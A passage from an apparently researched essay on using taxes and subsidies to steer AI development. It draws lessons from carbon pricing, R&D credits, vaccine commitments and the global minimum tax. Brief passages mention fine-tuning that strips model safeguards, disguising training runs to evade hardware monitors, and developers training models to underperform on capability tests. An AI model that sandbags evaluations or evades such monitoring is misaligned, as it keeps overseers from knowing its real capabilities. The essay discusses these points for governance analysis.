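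A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones, which is the pattern supporters of differential technological development hope for.

Companies also tended to keep inventing the same kinds of technology as before, as the 2012 model assumes, so a change of direction starts slowly but lasts. In a simulation with fuel prices 40% above their 2005 level, the stock of clean inventions overtook the stock of dirty ones after about 15 years.

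Research on electricity shows who does the extra inventing. In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (2023, journal version 2025), Dugoua and Gerarden followed 873,256 inventors of energy technology. Expensive natural gas makes solar, wind and nuclear power more competitive, so they tested whether inventors exposed to higher gas prices filed more clean patents. To rule out the possibility that clean inventions were affecting the gas price, they also ran a test using only the price change that followed the shale gas boom, which made gas cheap in North America from 2009 but not elsewhere.

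A 10% rise in gas prices led inventors already working on clean technology to produce about 5% more clean patents. The shale boom affected widely cited patents more strongly. Dugoua and Gerarden suggest that inventors expected the change to last, which made ambitious projects more worthwhile. A tax that companies expect the next government to repeal would probably have a weaker effect.

They then estimated that a lasting carbon price of $51 a tonne, which would raise gas prices by 54%, would increase clean patenting by 26% over ten years. About 71% of the extra patents would come from people who already worked on clean technology and 23% from people who had never patented before. Only 6.5% would come from people who had worked on fossil fuels, waste and biomass burning, or more efficient combustion. On average, only 10% of inventors active in energy patented in both clean technology and these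 other fields, while 30% patented only in clean technology and 60% only in the other fields.

A price can therefore increase clean invention without leading many inventors to switch from dirty technologies. If safety research works the same way, a sudden subsidy would mostly fund more work by people already in the field, and a government that wanted the field to grow faster would also have to pay for training.

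### The European carbon market

A policy may have a different effect from a change in fuel prices, which move for many reasons. The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, caps total emissions from power stations and factories. Their owners can trade permits to emit, and this trading sets the price of a permit.

The EU Emissions Trading System covers only plants that meet certain criteria, such as a minimum size, so two similar companies can face different treatment because one owns a plant just above the limit. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezlepretre, 2016) compares such companies and finds that the system increased low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% among those it regulated, with no detectable effect on others. Regulated companies produce only a small part of Europe's low-carbon inventions, so the total rose by nearly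 1%.

The carbon market sped up cleaner technologies without measurably reducing the regulated companies' patenting in other technologies. That is good news for climate policy, because the extra low-carbon research did not displace anything useful. But supporters of differential technological development also want to slow some technologies, as higher fuel prices did in the car industry while speeding up cleaner ones.

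Most later research also finds a positive but modest effect. *The impact of emissions trading systems on technological innovation for climate change* (Chen, Brockway and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 78 papers, chiefly on the European system and China's pilot markets. Most of the evidence suggested that emissions trading led to more investment, more patents and faster adoption of new technology, though a few studies found no effect or a negative one. The effect may be weaker for radical inventions and long-term work. Chen and colleagues mainly blame caps that were too loose and prices that were too uncertain.

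CIRCLE (2026), a research centre at Lund University, reports that European regions more exposed to a strict carbon market produce more green inventions, especially over longer periods. It also finds effects in neighbouring regions and in regions linked by trade. Calel and Dechezlepretre found no such effects outside the regulated companies, but they studied the market's early years and compared companies rather than regions.

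The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2026) reports that, among 6,550 listed manufacturers in 17 EU economies, an increase of one standard deviation in an index of market-based environmental policy was associated with 32.9% more clean patents. The average company had so few that this amounts to one extra patent for every 20 companies. The study found no significant effect on patents from rules that require companies to take specific actions. This suggests that taxes encourage invention more than rules do, but countries that choose market-based policies may differ in other ways that also encourage research. Rules can also succeed without leading to new patents, for example by requiring companies to install existing equipment.

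Some of the response may happen abroad. *Carbon Pricing and Cross-Border Innovation Spillovers* argues that companies developing clean technology sell to a world market, so a carbon price in one country can encourage inventors in another. A study that counts patents only where the price applies would then underestimate the effect.

Patents are an imperfect measure of whether a policy achieves its purpose. Davies (2025), in *Innovation and Emissions in Europe*, examined 20 manufacturing industries in 27 countries from 1995 to 2019. He found that simple comparisons exaggerate how much patents reduce emissions, and that new patents outside green technology may increase emissions.

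The evidence that carbon prices reduce emissions is stronger than the evidence that they redirect research. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and Khanna, 2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon pricing schemes. At least 17 cut emissions soon after they began. The statistically significant cuts ranged from 5% to 21%, or 4% to 15% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. A company can burn less fuel within a month, but a new research programme takes years. By analogy, a tax on harmful AI uses would probably reduce those uses sooner and more reliably than it changed what laboratories develop.

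### Research tax credits

Governments subsidise research through the tax system much more often than they tax dangerous research. In 2008, for example, Britain extended its more generous research tax relief to larger companies by raising the limit on their assets from €43 million to €86 million. In *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared companies just below the new limit with companies just above it. The relief roughly doubled research spending among those that qualified, and their patents rose by about 60%. The rise in patents suggests that the companies did more research, rather than just relabelling ordinary spending as research.

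The companies near the limit were modest in size, and many probably had trouble raising money for research. Leading AI developers can raise billions of dollars, so a credit may change their plans much less. It could matter more to small companies that build safety tools or test other companies' models.

The US credit for rare-disease drugs, on which Eyal and Arbel based their proposal, is closer to a subsidy for one kind of research. Congress introduced it in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, along with seven years of protection from competing versions of the same drug. In *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008), the economist Wesley Yin counted new clinical trials and found that the act produced a lasting increase for the more common of the rare diseases, but only a limited response for the rarest.

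A tax credit pays only part of the cost of research, so the company still needs customers to recover the rest. The credit might therefore do little to encourage safety research that customers have no reason to pay for. A government could instead pay the full cost with a grant, or promise to buy the result.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The largest test of such a promise was an advance market commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the commitment, which began in 2009. Manufacturers that agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose received an extra payment on their early doses. A company that promised a tenth of the target supply could earn a tenth of the fund.

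Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, economists who helped develop the idea, reviewed the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). By then, manufacturers had developed three suitable vaccines, and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. If none of those lives would have been saved without the commitment, its $1.5 billion would come to about $2,100 per life, on top of the ordinary price of the vaccines.

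People dispute how much credit the commitment deserves. GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished their vaccines when it began, and they were going to sell them in rich countries anyway. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, objected that most of the subsidy went to these two companies and that the price remained too high. The commitment was also slow to attract competition, since the third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, did not get World Health Organization approval for its vaccine until December 2019.

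Defenders reply that the commitment's main achievement was to increase supply. Companies had little reason to build factories for customers who could barely pay, and poor countries had often waited more than a decade for new vaccines. The programme had no control group, but Kremer and colleagues compared its pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which reached poor countries at about the same time without such a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in those countries caught up with the rest of the world almost five years sooner. The two vaccines differed in other ways, so the commitment may not explain the whole gap.

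This is reasonable evidence that a promise to buy can spread a product that is almost ready, but it is weak evidence on whether a promise can bring a distant invention into existence. Software that screens DNA orders already exists, and a purchase commitment could help it reach every supplier. MacAskill's superhuman systems for policy analysis and ethical deliberation are further off. A vaccine developer knew which bacterium to target and how to run a trial, but buyers of these systems would find it harder to specify in advance what the systems must do.

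### South Korea's cut in its automation credit

There is much less evidence on charging for automation itself. South Korea's so-called robot tax was a cut in a subsidy. Companies could deduct a few per cent of their spending on automated equipment from their tax bills, and in 2017 the government announced that it would reduce the deduction by up to two percentage points, which would add at most $20,000 to the cost of a $1 million machine.

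Faivre and Cen cite one evaluation suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. If that is right, companies respond even to a small change in how automation is taxed. But companies that hear in advance that a tax break will be cut may buy machines early, and the drop in purchases afterwards can be mistaken for a lasting response.

The Korean case is the closest to AI in subject, though not in purpose. It concerns how many machines companies buy and how many people they employ, not which machines engineers invent. The lower credit also applied to automation in general, whether a machine took over dangerous work or merely replaced a cashier.

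### How much tobacco money reached tobacco control

Tobacco taxes are a useful guide to whether governments would spend revenue from AI taxes on safety work, because governments collect large sums from a harmful product and could spend them on reducing the harm.

In 1998, the big US cigarette companies settled lawsuits by 46 states over the cost of treating smokers. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. The settlement did not require the states to spend the money on tobacco control. According to the US Government Accountability Office, the states allocated about 30% of the payments from 2000 to 2005 to health care, 23% to budget shortfalls and 3.5% to tobacco control.

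The share of tobacco revenue that states spend on reducing smoking stayed low. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, calculated that the states would collect $25.9 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes in fiscal year 2024 and spend 2.8% of it on preventing smoking and helping people quit. At that rate, the invented AI schedule, which raises $19.5 billion a year, would provide about $550 million a year for safety.

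In 1988 California voters passed a law that added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes and reserved 20% of the revenue for health education and 5% for research. Politicians diverted part of the education money to medical care in the 1990s, and health groups had to sue to get it back, but the state still ran a large campaign against smoking for years. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller (2010) compared California with a weighted mix of other states that matched its trend in cigarette sales before the tax. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person each year than the comparison predicted. This estimate combines the effects of the higher price and the campaign, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reserved money.

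Since 2001, Thailand has charged producers and importers of tobacco and alcohol 2% on top of their excise tax. The money goes directly to a health foundation without passing through the yearly budget, which makes it harder to divert. The foundation works on exercise, road safety and other subjects as well as smoking.

The contrast suggests that an AI safety fund should have a share of the revenue set by law, and preferably its own account. If the government only promised that the tax would "support safety", the money could be spent on anything else in the budget. Earmarking also has a drawback, because the fund shrinks if the tax succeeds. That is tolerable for tobacco, since fewer smokers need less help, but a tax that drove away openly sold dangerous AI services could cut the safety budget while secret projects continued.

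### What carries over to AI

Differential taxation depends on the claim that prices can change what companies invent as well as what they sell, and the energy studies support that claim. Their percentages are a poor guide to AI, partly because companies take years to respond. Dugoua and Gerarden allowed up to three years for a higher gas price to affect patents. If an AI developer's compute grew fourfold each year, it would increase 64-fold in that time. AI laboratories can redirect a team faster than an energy company can, but nobody has measured how they respond to a tax.

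The larger difference from AI is that clean and dirty engines are separate products. A patent examiner can distinguish a battery from a piston, and better pistons do little for batteries. Acemoglu and colleagues assume this separation in their main model, where a subsidy for clean research leaves dirty technology unchanged. In AI, a better training method may improve both models that design vaccines and models that design pathogens. If subsidised medical research raised medical ability by 10% and pathogen design by 6%, medical ability would improve more, but the danger from pathogen design would still increase.

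Wind power also takes customers from coal, which is why the model's government can eventually withdraw its support. A cancer-screening system takes no customers from a fraud tool, so subsidising cancer screening would not shrink the market for fraud tools, and the tax on them would have to be permanent.

The theory fits better where two AI systems do the same job at different levels of risk. For example, a coding assistant with strong protection against misuse competes directly with one that has none. If a temporary subsidy gave the safer assistant more users and more research, that assistant might keep its lead after the subsidy ended. Arbel's credit for certified systems would work this way, but a schedule that subsidises medicine and taxes hacking would not, because those uses don't compete with each other.

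Carbon is also much easier to tax. A litre of petrol releases the same amount of carbon dioxide whatever the trip is for, so the tax authority does not need to know the driver's purpose. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradable permits for the compute used in high-stakes training, but concedes that "Compute is not harm". He would therefore have independent evaluators adjust the number of permits required to the risk. A training run of 100 units might need 80 permits if the developer had strong safeguards and 150 if it had weak ones. Carbon markets never needed that adjustment, and its accuracy would depend on how well the evaluators judged the risk.

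## Telling harmful AI uses from beneficial ones

To charge different rates for different uses, officials would have to find out what people do with an AI system and put a price on the effects. Most technical work so far has addressed easier problems, such as measuring how much AI people use and detecting whether a chip is training a model or running one.

### Counting tokens

Irwin and colleagues, who want a token tax to replace revenue lost to automation, propose a three-stage audit. Cloud companies would carry it out, since they often run AI companies' models and already record how much computing those companies use.

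The audit begins with a black-box check, in which the cloud company compares the reported number of tokens with its own logs without looking inside the model. This check is easy to defeat because the same text can be split into tokens in several valid ways, some models produce reasoning that the customer never sees, and an AI company can secretly run a cheaper model than the one it names.

If the check fails, the auditor charges a norm-based rate, which assumes an average number of tokens for that type of model and language. Norway taxes oil companies in a similar way. If the norm fails too, the AI company must open its process for generating text to an outside auditor. Companies resist these white-box audits because they expose trade secrets. But Irwin and colleagues concede that the two earlier stages are still unsolved, so a token tax introduced today would depend on white-box audits.

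The norm can also encourage companies to underreport. Suppose the tax is $1 per million tokens, the norm is 800 tokens per request, and a company handles 10 million requests a month. If it reports 300 tokens per request, it owes $3,000, which the norm raises to $8,000. But if its model reasons at length and uses 5,000 tokens per request, an honest report would mean a tax of $50,000. Unless the law added a penalty for underreporting, the company would save $42,000 a month by reporting 300 tokens and paying the tax set by the norm.

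Invoices would help officials check ordinary sales, since Irwin and colleagues would set the tax as a percentage of what the customer pays. A company that bills by the token gains by overstating the count to its customers and understating it to the tax authority, so officials could compare the two figures. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a US think tank, is more sceptical. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), he asks how anyone could identify one token when software can divide and rearrange tokens endlessly.

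The audit cannot yet cover companies that download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, because they have no cloud provider to check them and no invoice for tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest registering advanced chips internationally and using secure hardware to confirm what a chip has run, but they present both as research topics. This gap matters more for differential taxation than for a flat token tax, because the users who face the highest rates have the most to gain from running a model privately.

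Even a perfect count of tokens would not show what they were used for. Irwin and colleagues want separate tax rates for different families of models, so a thousand tokens of fraudulent messages would be taxed the same as a thousand tokens of homework help from the same model.

### What usage studies can classify

AI companies know more about what people use AI for than their token counts show. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Handa, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic used an automated system to match more than four million conversations with the Claude chatbot to a US government list of work tasks. Software development and writing made up nearly half of the total. Claude helped a person with a task in 57% of cases and did the task with little involvement from the person in the other 43%.

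*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI researchers and their co-authors, similarly classifies messages from consumer accounts. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations.

These studies show that software can sort conversations by subject on a very large scale without a person reading each one. Irwin and colleagues suggest using such data, from Anthropic and the search company Perplexity, to keep the norm rates up to date. But taxing AI uses by social value also requires knowing what happens after the conversation ends. The conversation may not show whether a user who had Claude write a complete report saved an afternoon or dismissed an analyst, or whether the sender of a persuasive letter is a charity or a fraudster.

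Rare harms are also hard to tax accurately. Suppose one request in 10,000 is for fraud, and a classifier correctly judges 99% of both fraudulent and innocent requests. Out of a million requests, it catches 99 of the 100 fraudulent ones but also flags about 10,000 innocent ones. About 99% of the people who receive the high tax bill would have done nothing wrong. A company studying broad trends can tolerate such errors, but a tax authority has to defend each bill on appeal. It would also have to link each classification to a named customer, whereas the companies' studies report only totals.

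### Telling training from use

Taxing frontier R&D more heavily than office assistance requires distinguishing training a model from running it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that cloud companies can classify workloads accurately when their customers cooperate. An uncooperative customer can split a job between several providers. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that apparently separate customers of one provider may be working for the same developer. They also warn against using arithmetic precision to identify training, because developers sometimes train large models at low precision.

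In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described deliberate evasion as untested. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) have since tested it in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They measured the electric current that an Nvidia chip drew while running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of job. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. It was less accurate against some attempts to disguise training, but an additional test recovered most of the lost accuracy.

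The disguises tested slowed training by 28% to 69%, which is encouraging for a tax. A developer whose training slows by 28% pays about 39% more for the same amount of training, so paying a 25% tax would be cheaper than disguising it. A developer facing a ban cannot choose to pay a tax instead. However, someone may still find a cheaper disguise.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach, recording the current during permitted work and having software flag anything that looked different. The software caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method fails if the original recordings are incomplete or the operator has tampered with them. False alarms could also overwhelm inspectors. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an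 hour, though a single alarm is too few to estimate the rate well.

Both experiments used one chip and required an inspector's probe attached to the hardware. They also identified the kind of computing but not its purpose, so a model for vaccine design and a model for pathogen design would both register as training. A cloud company could ask customers who they are and what the computing is for, as banks do with large accounts, but a dishonest customer would give a harmless-sounding answer.

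### Putting a price on the harm

Even if officials knew every use, they would still have to price its effects. Faivre and Cen list the measurement problems for each type of harm:

| Harm | Who bears the cost | What makes it hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres' demand for electricity and water | Nearby residents | AI shares data centres with other computing, and the damage depends on local supplies |
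| Lost jobs | Workers and governments | AI may replace workers, help them or do some of each |
| Misinformation | Readers, platforms and public institutions | Damage spreads widely and rarely traces back to one output |
| Discrimination | People wrongly refused jobs, loans or care | Individual cases are hard to detect or link to one system |
| Loss of privacy | People whose data companies collect | Damage may stay hidden until somebody misuses the data |
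| Cyberattacks | Victims and operators of infrastructure | Nobody knows in advance which abilities attackers will exploit |
| Catastrophe | Everyone, including future generations | The probability and size of the loss are speculative |

Better records would help with the first two rows. Meters already measure a data centre's water use, for example, but someone still has to decide what the water is worth. Faivre and Cen note that using a gallon does more damage in a dry region than in a wet one. If a gallon does 5 cents of damage in the dry region and 1 cent in the wet one, a uniform tax of 3 cents a gallon is wrong in both and gives companies no reason to build where water is plentiful.

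Better records would not be enough to measure the harm from misinformation and cyberattacks. An official could know exactly how many false messages a system produced without knowing how many people believed them or what those people did as a result.

The table covers only harms, but setting a subsidy also requires a price for benefits. Health agencies have methods for valuing a year of life, which would help in valuing a disease-screening system. A system that helps a parliament write better laws would be much harder to value.

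### The PHP flaws

A discovery in 2026 shows why AI's skill at finding software flaws may deserve both a subsidy and a tax. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers used AI to find two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws let a stranger run code on almost any server that uses PHP. The security company Calif found one of them in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's security company Wiz independently found both some weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI. PHP's developers released repairs on October 21.

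Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, ranks the flaw among the most consequential security discoveries by AI so far. The audit that found it looks like an ideal use of AI to subsidise, since anyone who runs or visits a website benefits and most of them pay nothing for it.

An attacker would have asked the model for much the same thing. Calif used only generally available models and no special tools, and PHP's source code is public. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, the researchers turned an old bug into working attacks within two weeks. Defenders often build an attack to prove that a flaw is serious, so the output does not show the user's purpose either. The social value depended on what the researchers did next, which was to tell PHP's developers.

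Suppose an audit by a defender is worth $5,000 to outsiders on average, and an audit by an attacker does $1 million of harm. If one auditor in 1,000 is an attacker, the average audit does about $4,000 of good and should be subsidised. If one in 100 is an attacker, the average audit does about $5,000 of harm and should be taxed under the formula. Officials would need to know whether attackers make up more or less than about one in 200 auditors, which is hard to find out because attackers do not identify themselves.

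A tax based on the average could also backfire. Volunteers who maintain free software could not pay $5,000 per audit, while criminals who expected to steal $100,000 could. If the 99 defenders in a group of 100 stopped auditing and the attacker carried on, total harm to outsiders would rise from about $500,000 to $1 million.

One solution is to tax everyone at first and refund those who report what they find. PHP's official notice credits the researchers from Calif, Wiz and OpenAI, so a tax authority would have had a public record to check. But most honest searches find nothing serious, so a refund that required a confirmed flaw would penalise them. If the refund covered every search, an attacker could get its money back by claiming to have found nothing.

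It is easier to check who a user is than whether their use is harmful. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access for defenders with few resources, and a government could similarly give credits to software maintainers, hospitals and approved security companies. These credits would strengthen defence but do little to slow attackers, who would still pay the ordinary price.

The amount of the credit would be debatable too. Wiz found the same flaws weeks after Calif did, so Calif's audit may have only brought the repair forward by weeks. Speed was still valuable, since Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports attempted attacks before the repairs were out. The model's contribution was also only part of what made the discovery beneficial. Organising the response took work that no charge on AI use would measure, and OpenAI's *Patch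 the Planet* describes two months of coordination with PHP's maintainers, researchers and security companies.

### Relabelling for a tax cut

When a tax rate depends on how a company describes its work, some companies will change the description. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, measured such relabelling in a programme that cut profit tax for companies whose research spending exceeded a set share of sales. Before 2008, the threshold was 5%, and qualifying companies paid 15% tax instead of the standard 33%. A reform then lowered the standard rate to 25% and set the threshold at 3% for large companies, 4% for medium ones and 6% for small ones.

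Suppose a large company has sales of 300 million yuan and a taxable profit of 30 million. It must spend 9 million yuan on research to qualify but has spent only 8.5 million. If it reclassifies half a million yuan of office costs as research, its tax falls from 7.5 million to 4.5 million.

Many companies reported research spending just above the threshold, and their other administrative costs dropped sharply at the same point. Chen and colleagues estimate that the programme raised reported research in 2011 by 25% at large companies, 17% at medium ones and 10% at small ones. On average, 24.2% of reported research was other spending relabelled as research.

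If the same share applied to the 25% credit for AI security research, a company that claimed $100 million would have done about $76 million of real research and received $25 million. The government would pay 33 cents instead of 25 for each dollar of real research, and some of that research would have happened anyway. The rise in patents after Britain's research relief suggests that relabelling may be less common elsewhere.

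The Chinese results also suggest how to limit relabelling. Companies had to apply and pass a special audit, and the programme made false claims costlier by concentrating on fewer companies. Chen and colleagues find that where relabelling is common, a programme with a threshold can stimulate real research more cheaply than a credit open to everyone. An AI safety credit could go to a short list of closely audited projects.

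AI companies may be harder to check than Chinese manufacturers. China's tax authority keeps invoices between companies, which made purchases difficult to fake, so companies mostly reclassified real costs instead. When an AI laboratory uses its own chips, no outside supplier's invoice can confirm how much computing went to safety. Faivre and Cen expect companies to describe internal work as something other than AI, or to split into specialised companies to reduce how much of their activity is taxed.

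### Retraining a permitted model

A correct label can also become wrong after a government has approved a model's tax or subsidy rate, because fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a small amount of new data) can change what the model does. MacAskill raised this risk in his article for Forethought.

Removing a safeguard can be very cheap. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Teaching a model a difficult skill it lacks usually takes more data and computing. A subsidised biology model that could design pathogens if its safeguards were removed is therefore a greater risk than one whose developers left out the necessary knowledge. Officials could pay the full subsidy only for the second kind.

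Governments could also pay the subsidy only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. The developer could then inspect the data that customers use for fine-tuning and report those who adapt the model for a heavily taxed use. Once the developer releases the weights, anyone can retrain the model in private, and the developer cannot recall the copies. However, this condition would deny support to open medical models, which poor hospitals could otherwise run for free.

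### Who decides what society values

Someone would also have to decide which effects count as good. A legislature could set the principles and leave the rates to an independent commission, as Irwin and colleagues propose for their norm rates. The commission would know more about AI than most legislators, but voters could not remove its members, and many of its decisions would be about values as much as technology. Faivre and Cen worry that AI companies would have far more influence over the details than the scattered public that bears the harm, because the companies have money and technical staff. They cite evidence that companies that lobby more pay lower effective tax rates.

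Countries would disagree about which AI uses are harmful even if nobody lobbied. The European Union bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, while Chinese police use it widely. A government may regard software that floods social media with criticism of its rule as dangerous disinformation, while its opponents regard it as a defence of free speech. A country with too few workers may welcome automation that a country with high youth unemployment would want to tax. Intelligence agencies also tend to value their own hacking tools and fear those that others hold.

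Averaging countries' valuations would not resolve their disagreement. Suppose three countries value one use of a surveillance system at −$5, −$1 and +$4. The average implies a tax of 67 cents, which is too low for the first country and would make the third country tax a use it wants to subsidise.

Countries that agree about a harm may still price it differently. The US value of about $10 million per life reflects what people will pay to reduce their own risk, and people in poorer countries can afford less. If each use of a service carried a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone, the tax would be $10 at the US value and $1 in a country that used $1 million. Companies would then have an incentive to sell riskier services in poorer countries. A common value would remove that incentive, but it would impose a price on poor countries that their own citizens might not choose.

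An agreement could avoid much of this disagreement by covering only harms that cross borders and that almost every government fears, such as engineered pandemics and AI systems that escape human control. Each country could set its own rates for surveillance, automation and political speech. Governments would still argue about how likely the shared dangers are, but new evidence can narrow that kind of disagreement.

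### Simpler taxes

Supporters' simplest reply to these difficulties is to tax only a few clearly dangerous activities. MacAskill's restrictions are similarly narrow, and a short list would let officials examine each case closely. Taxing a dangerous activity rather than banning it makes sense where it has lawful users, such as laboratories licensed to use AI that can redesign viruses. Where it has none, governments should arguably ban it. But a short list would raise little money and would not address everyday harms.

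Another reply is that rates don't have to be precise. In the earlier example of a service that does $4 of harm per unit, the correct tax leaves society $8 million better off. Rough rates would do as follows:

| Rate per unit | Effect on society |
|---|---|
| $2 tax | +$6 million |
| $3 tax | +$7.5 million |
| $4 tax | +$8 million |
| $8 tax | $0 |
| $4 subsidy | −$24 million |

A tax at half the correct rate achieves three-quarters of the benefit, while one at twice the rate achieves nothing. Mistaking the harmful use for a beneficial one and subsidising it does three times as much harm as the correct tax would have done good. Officials could therefore use three or four broad categories, set low rates, and neither tax nor subsidise uses when nobody knows whether they do more good than harm. This argument is strong for ordinary harms but fails for catastrophic ones, where a tax at half the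 correct rate might let a disaster happen. Broad categories would also create steep jumps in the rate, and firms would probably cluster around them, as Chinese companies did just above the research threshold.

A government could instead tax models on what they can do, regardless of how people use them, as felipecalerof suggests for finished models. Evaluators would test each model before release, which is far less work than classifying billions of requests, and officials would not need to read private conversations. A tax on computing operations would be even easier to audit, but Irwin and colleagues note that the tax owed would halve whenever developers found a way to produce the same output with half the operations.

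Capability is a better guide to danger than the number of operations, but developers could train a model to do badly on capability tests. The tax would also fall as heavily on a defender such as Calif as on an attacker using the same model. A credit for approved defenders could correct that. It would be easier to administer than a surcharge on attackers, because hospitals and software maintainers would have a reason to show officials their records to claim it, while attackers would have a reason to hide theirs.

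## How nations have fared in agreeing on taxes

Even governments that agree about the harm an AI use does, and can measure that harm, have a reason to tax the use too lightly, because each tends to count only the harm to its own people.

### Why one country taxes too little

A country that bears 20% of the world's harm from an activity has reason to tax it at only 20% of the full corrective rate. Suppose five countries use an AI service, and every unit used does $5 of harm, $1 in each country. The right tax for the five together is $5 a unit, but a government that counts only its own losses will choose $1.

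| Policy | Units sold in all five | Gain to each country taxing at $5 | Gain to each country taxing at $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tax at $1 | 45 million | – | $4.5 million |
| All tax at $5 | 25 million | $12.5 million | – |
| Four tax at $5, one at $1 | 29 million | $8.5 million | $20.5 million |

Compared with having no tax, each of the five countries gains $12.5 million when all of them charge a $5 tax. But any one of them could gain another $8 million by dropping back to $1 while the other four kept their tax at $5 and went on protecting it, which economists call free-riding. If all five do this, each gains only $4.5 million.

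Leakage lowers a country's own best rate further. If 60% of the units that a tax drives out of a country reappear elsewhere, then cutting one unit at home spares that country only 40 cents of harm instead of $1. Its best rate is

national tax = full rate × country's share of the harm × (1 − leakage) = $5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = $0.40,

or 8% of the full rate. AI can leak in several ways. A company can move its servers, and customers can sign up with a foreign service. A tax that reduces demand for chips in one country can also make them cheaper for developers everywhere else.

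Free-riding is a weaker objection when the harm is enormous. A country that would bear only a fifth of the damage from a catastrophe would still lose far more than most taxes cost, so it might gain by restraining a very dangerous activity even if no other country did. But that holds only if its restraint lowers the risk, and in the race that Bostrom described, each country expects the harm whether or not it holds back.

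### The global minimum corporate tax

The most successful recent tax agreement is meant to limit how far countries undercut one another's taxes on profits. According to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, more than 135 countries joined the plan in 2021. It came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Under the plan, multinational groups with revenue above €750 million must pay at least 15% on their profits in each country where they operate.

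Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. The group owes another €10 million, which that country has the first right to collect. If it declines, the parent company's home country can collect the money, and if that country also declines, other countries where the group operates can. A tax haven that declines therefore saves the company nothing and loses the revenue. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls. Ireland expects €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

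More than 60 countries and territories now apply the global minimum tax. Reuters' *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue, not job losses* reports an OECD estimate that the tax raised €79–109 billion in 2024, its first year, or 2.4–3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts. The OECD compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it. The companies above it paid higher rates, but there was little evidence that they cut investment or jobs. However, such effects may take more than a year to appear, and the OECD helped create the scheme it is assessing. In a separate modelling study, the OECD (2026) estimated that the tax would reduce profit shifting by 23–45%, possibly after some delay.

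The United States won special terms. President Trump withdrew from the plan in January 2025, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax, known as section 899 or the "revenge tax". After Congress dropped it, the G7 countries announced in June 2025 that they would exempt multinationals with American parent companies from the main rules, according to Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026). The stated reason was that US law already taxes these companies enough, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A wider body of 147 countries and territories adopted the exemption in January 2026 and will review it by 2029.

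Other countries can therefore no longer collect the top-up tax on what an American group earns in a tax haven. The accounting firm Grant Thornton points out that the haven itself still can, because the exemption does not cover domestic top-up taxes. The exemption still costs other governments money. Swissinfo reports that Switzerland will probably raise less than the 1.5–3.5 billion francs its government expected, partly because of the American terms.

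An AI agreement could copy the top-up rule. If a developer's home country charged less than the agreed minimum on a harmful use, other members could collect the difference on the developer's sales to their residents. Governments could still charge more than the minimum, which suits countries that price the same harm differently. But an exemption for US companies would weaken an AI tax much more than it would a general profits tax, because those companies develop most of the leading models.

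### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax is a charge, usually a few per cent, on the revenue a large technology company earns from a country's users. Governments introduced these taxes because corporate tax mostly reaches companies with offices or staff in the country. A country can charge a digital services tax without a treaty, and more than a dozen have one, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). These taxes are the nearest existing equivalent to an AI tax that each country charges on its own users.

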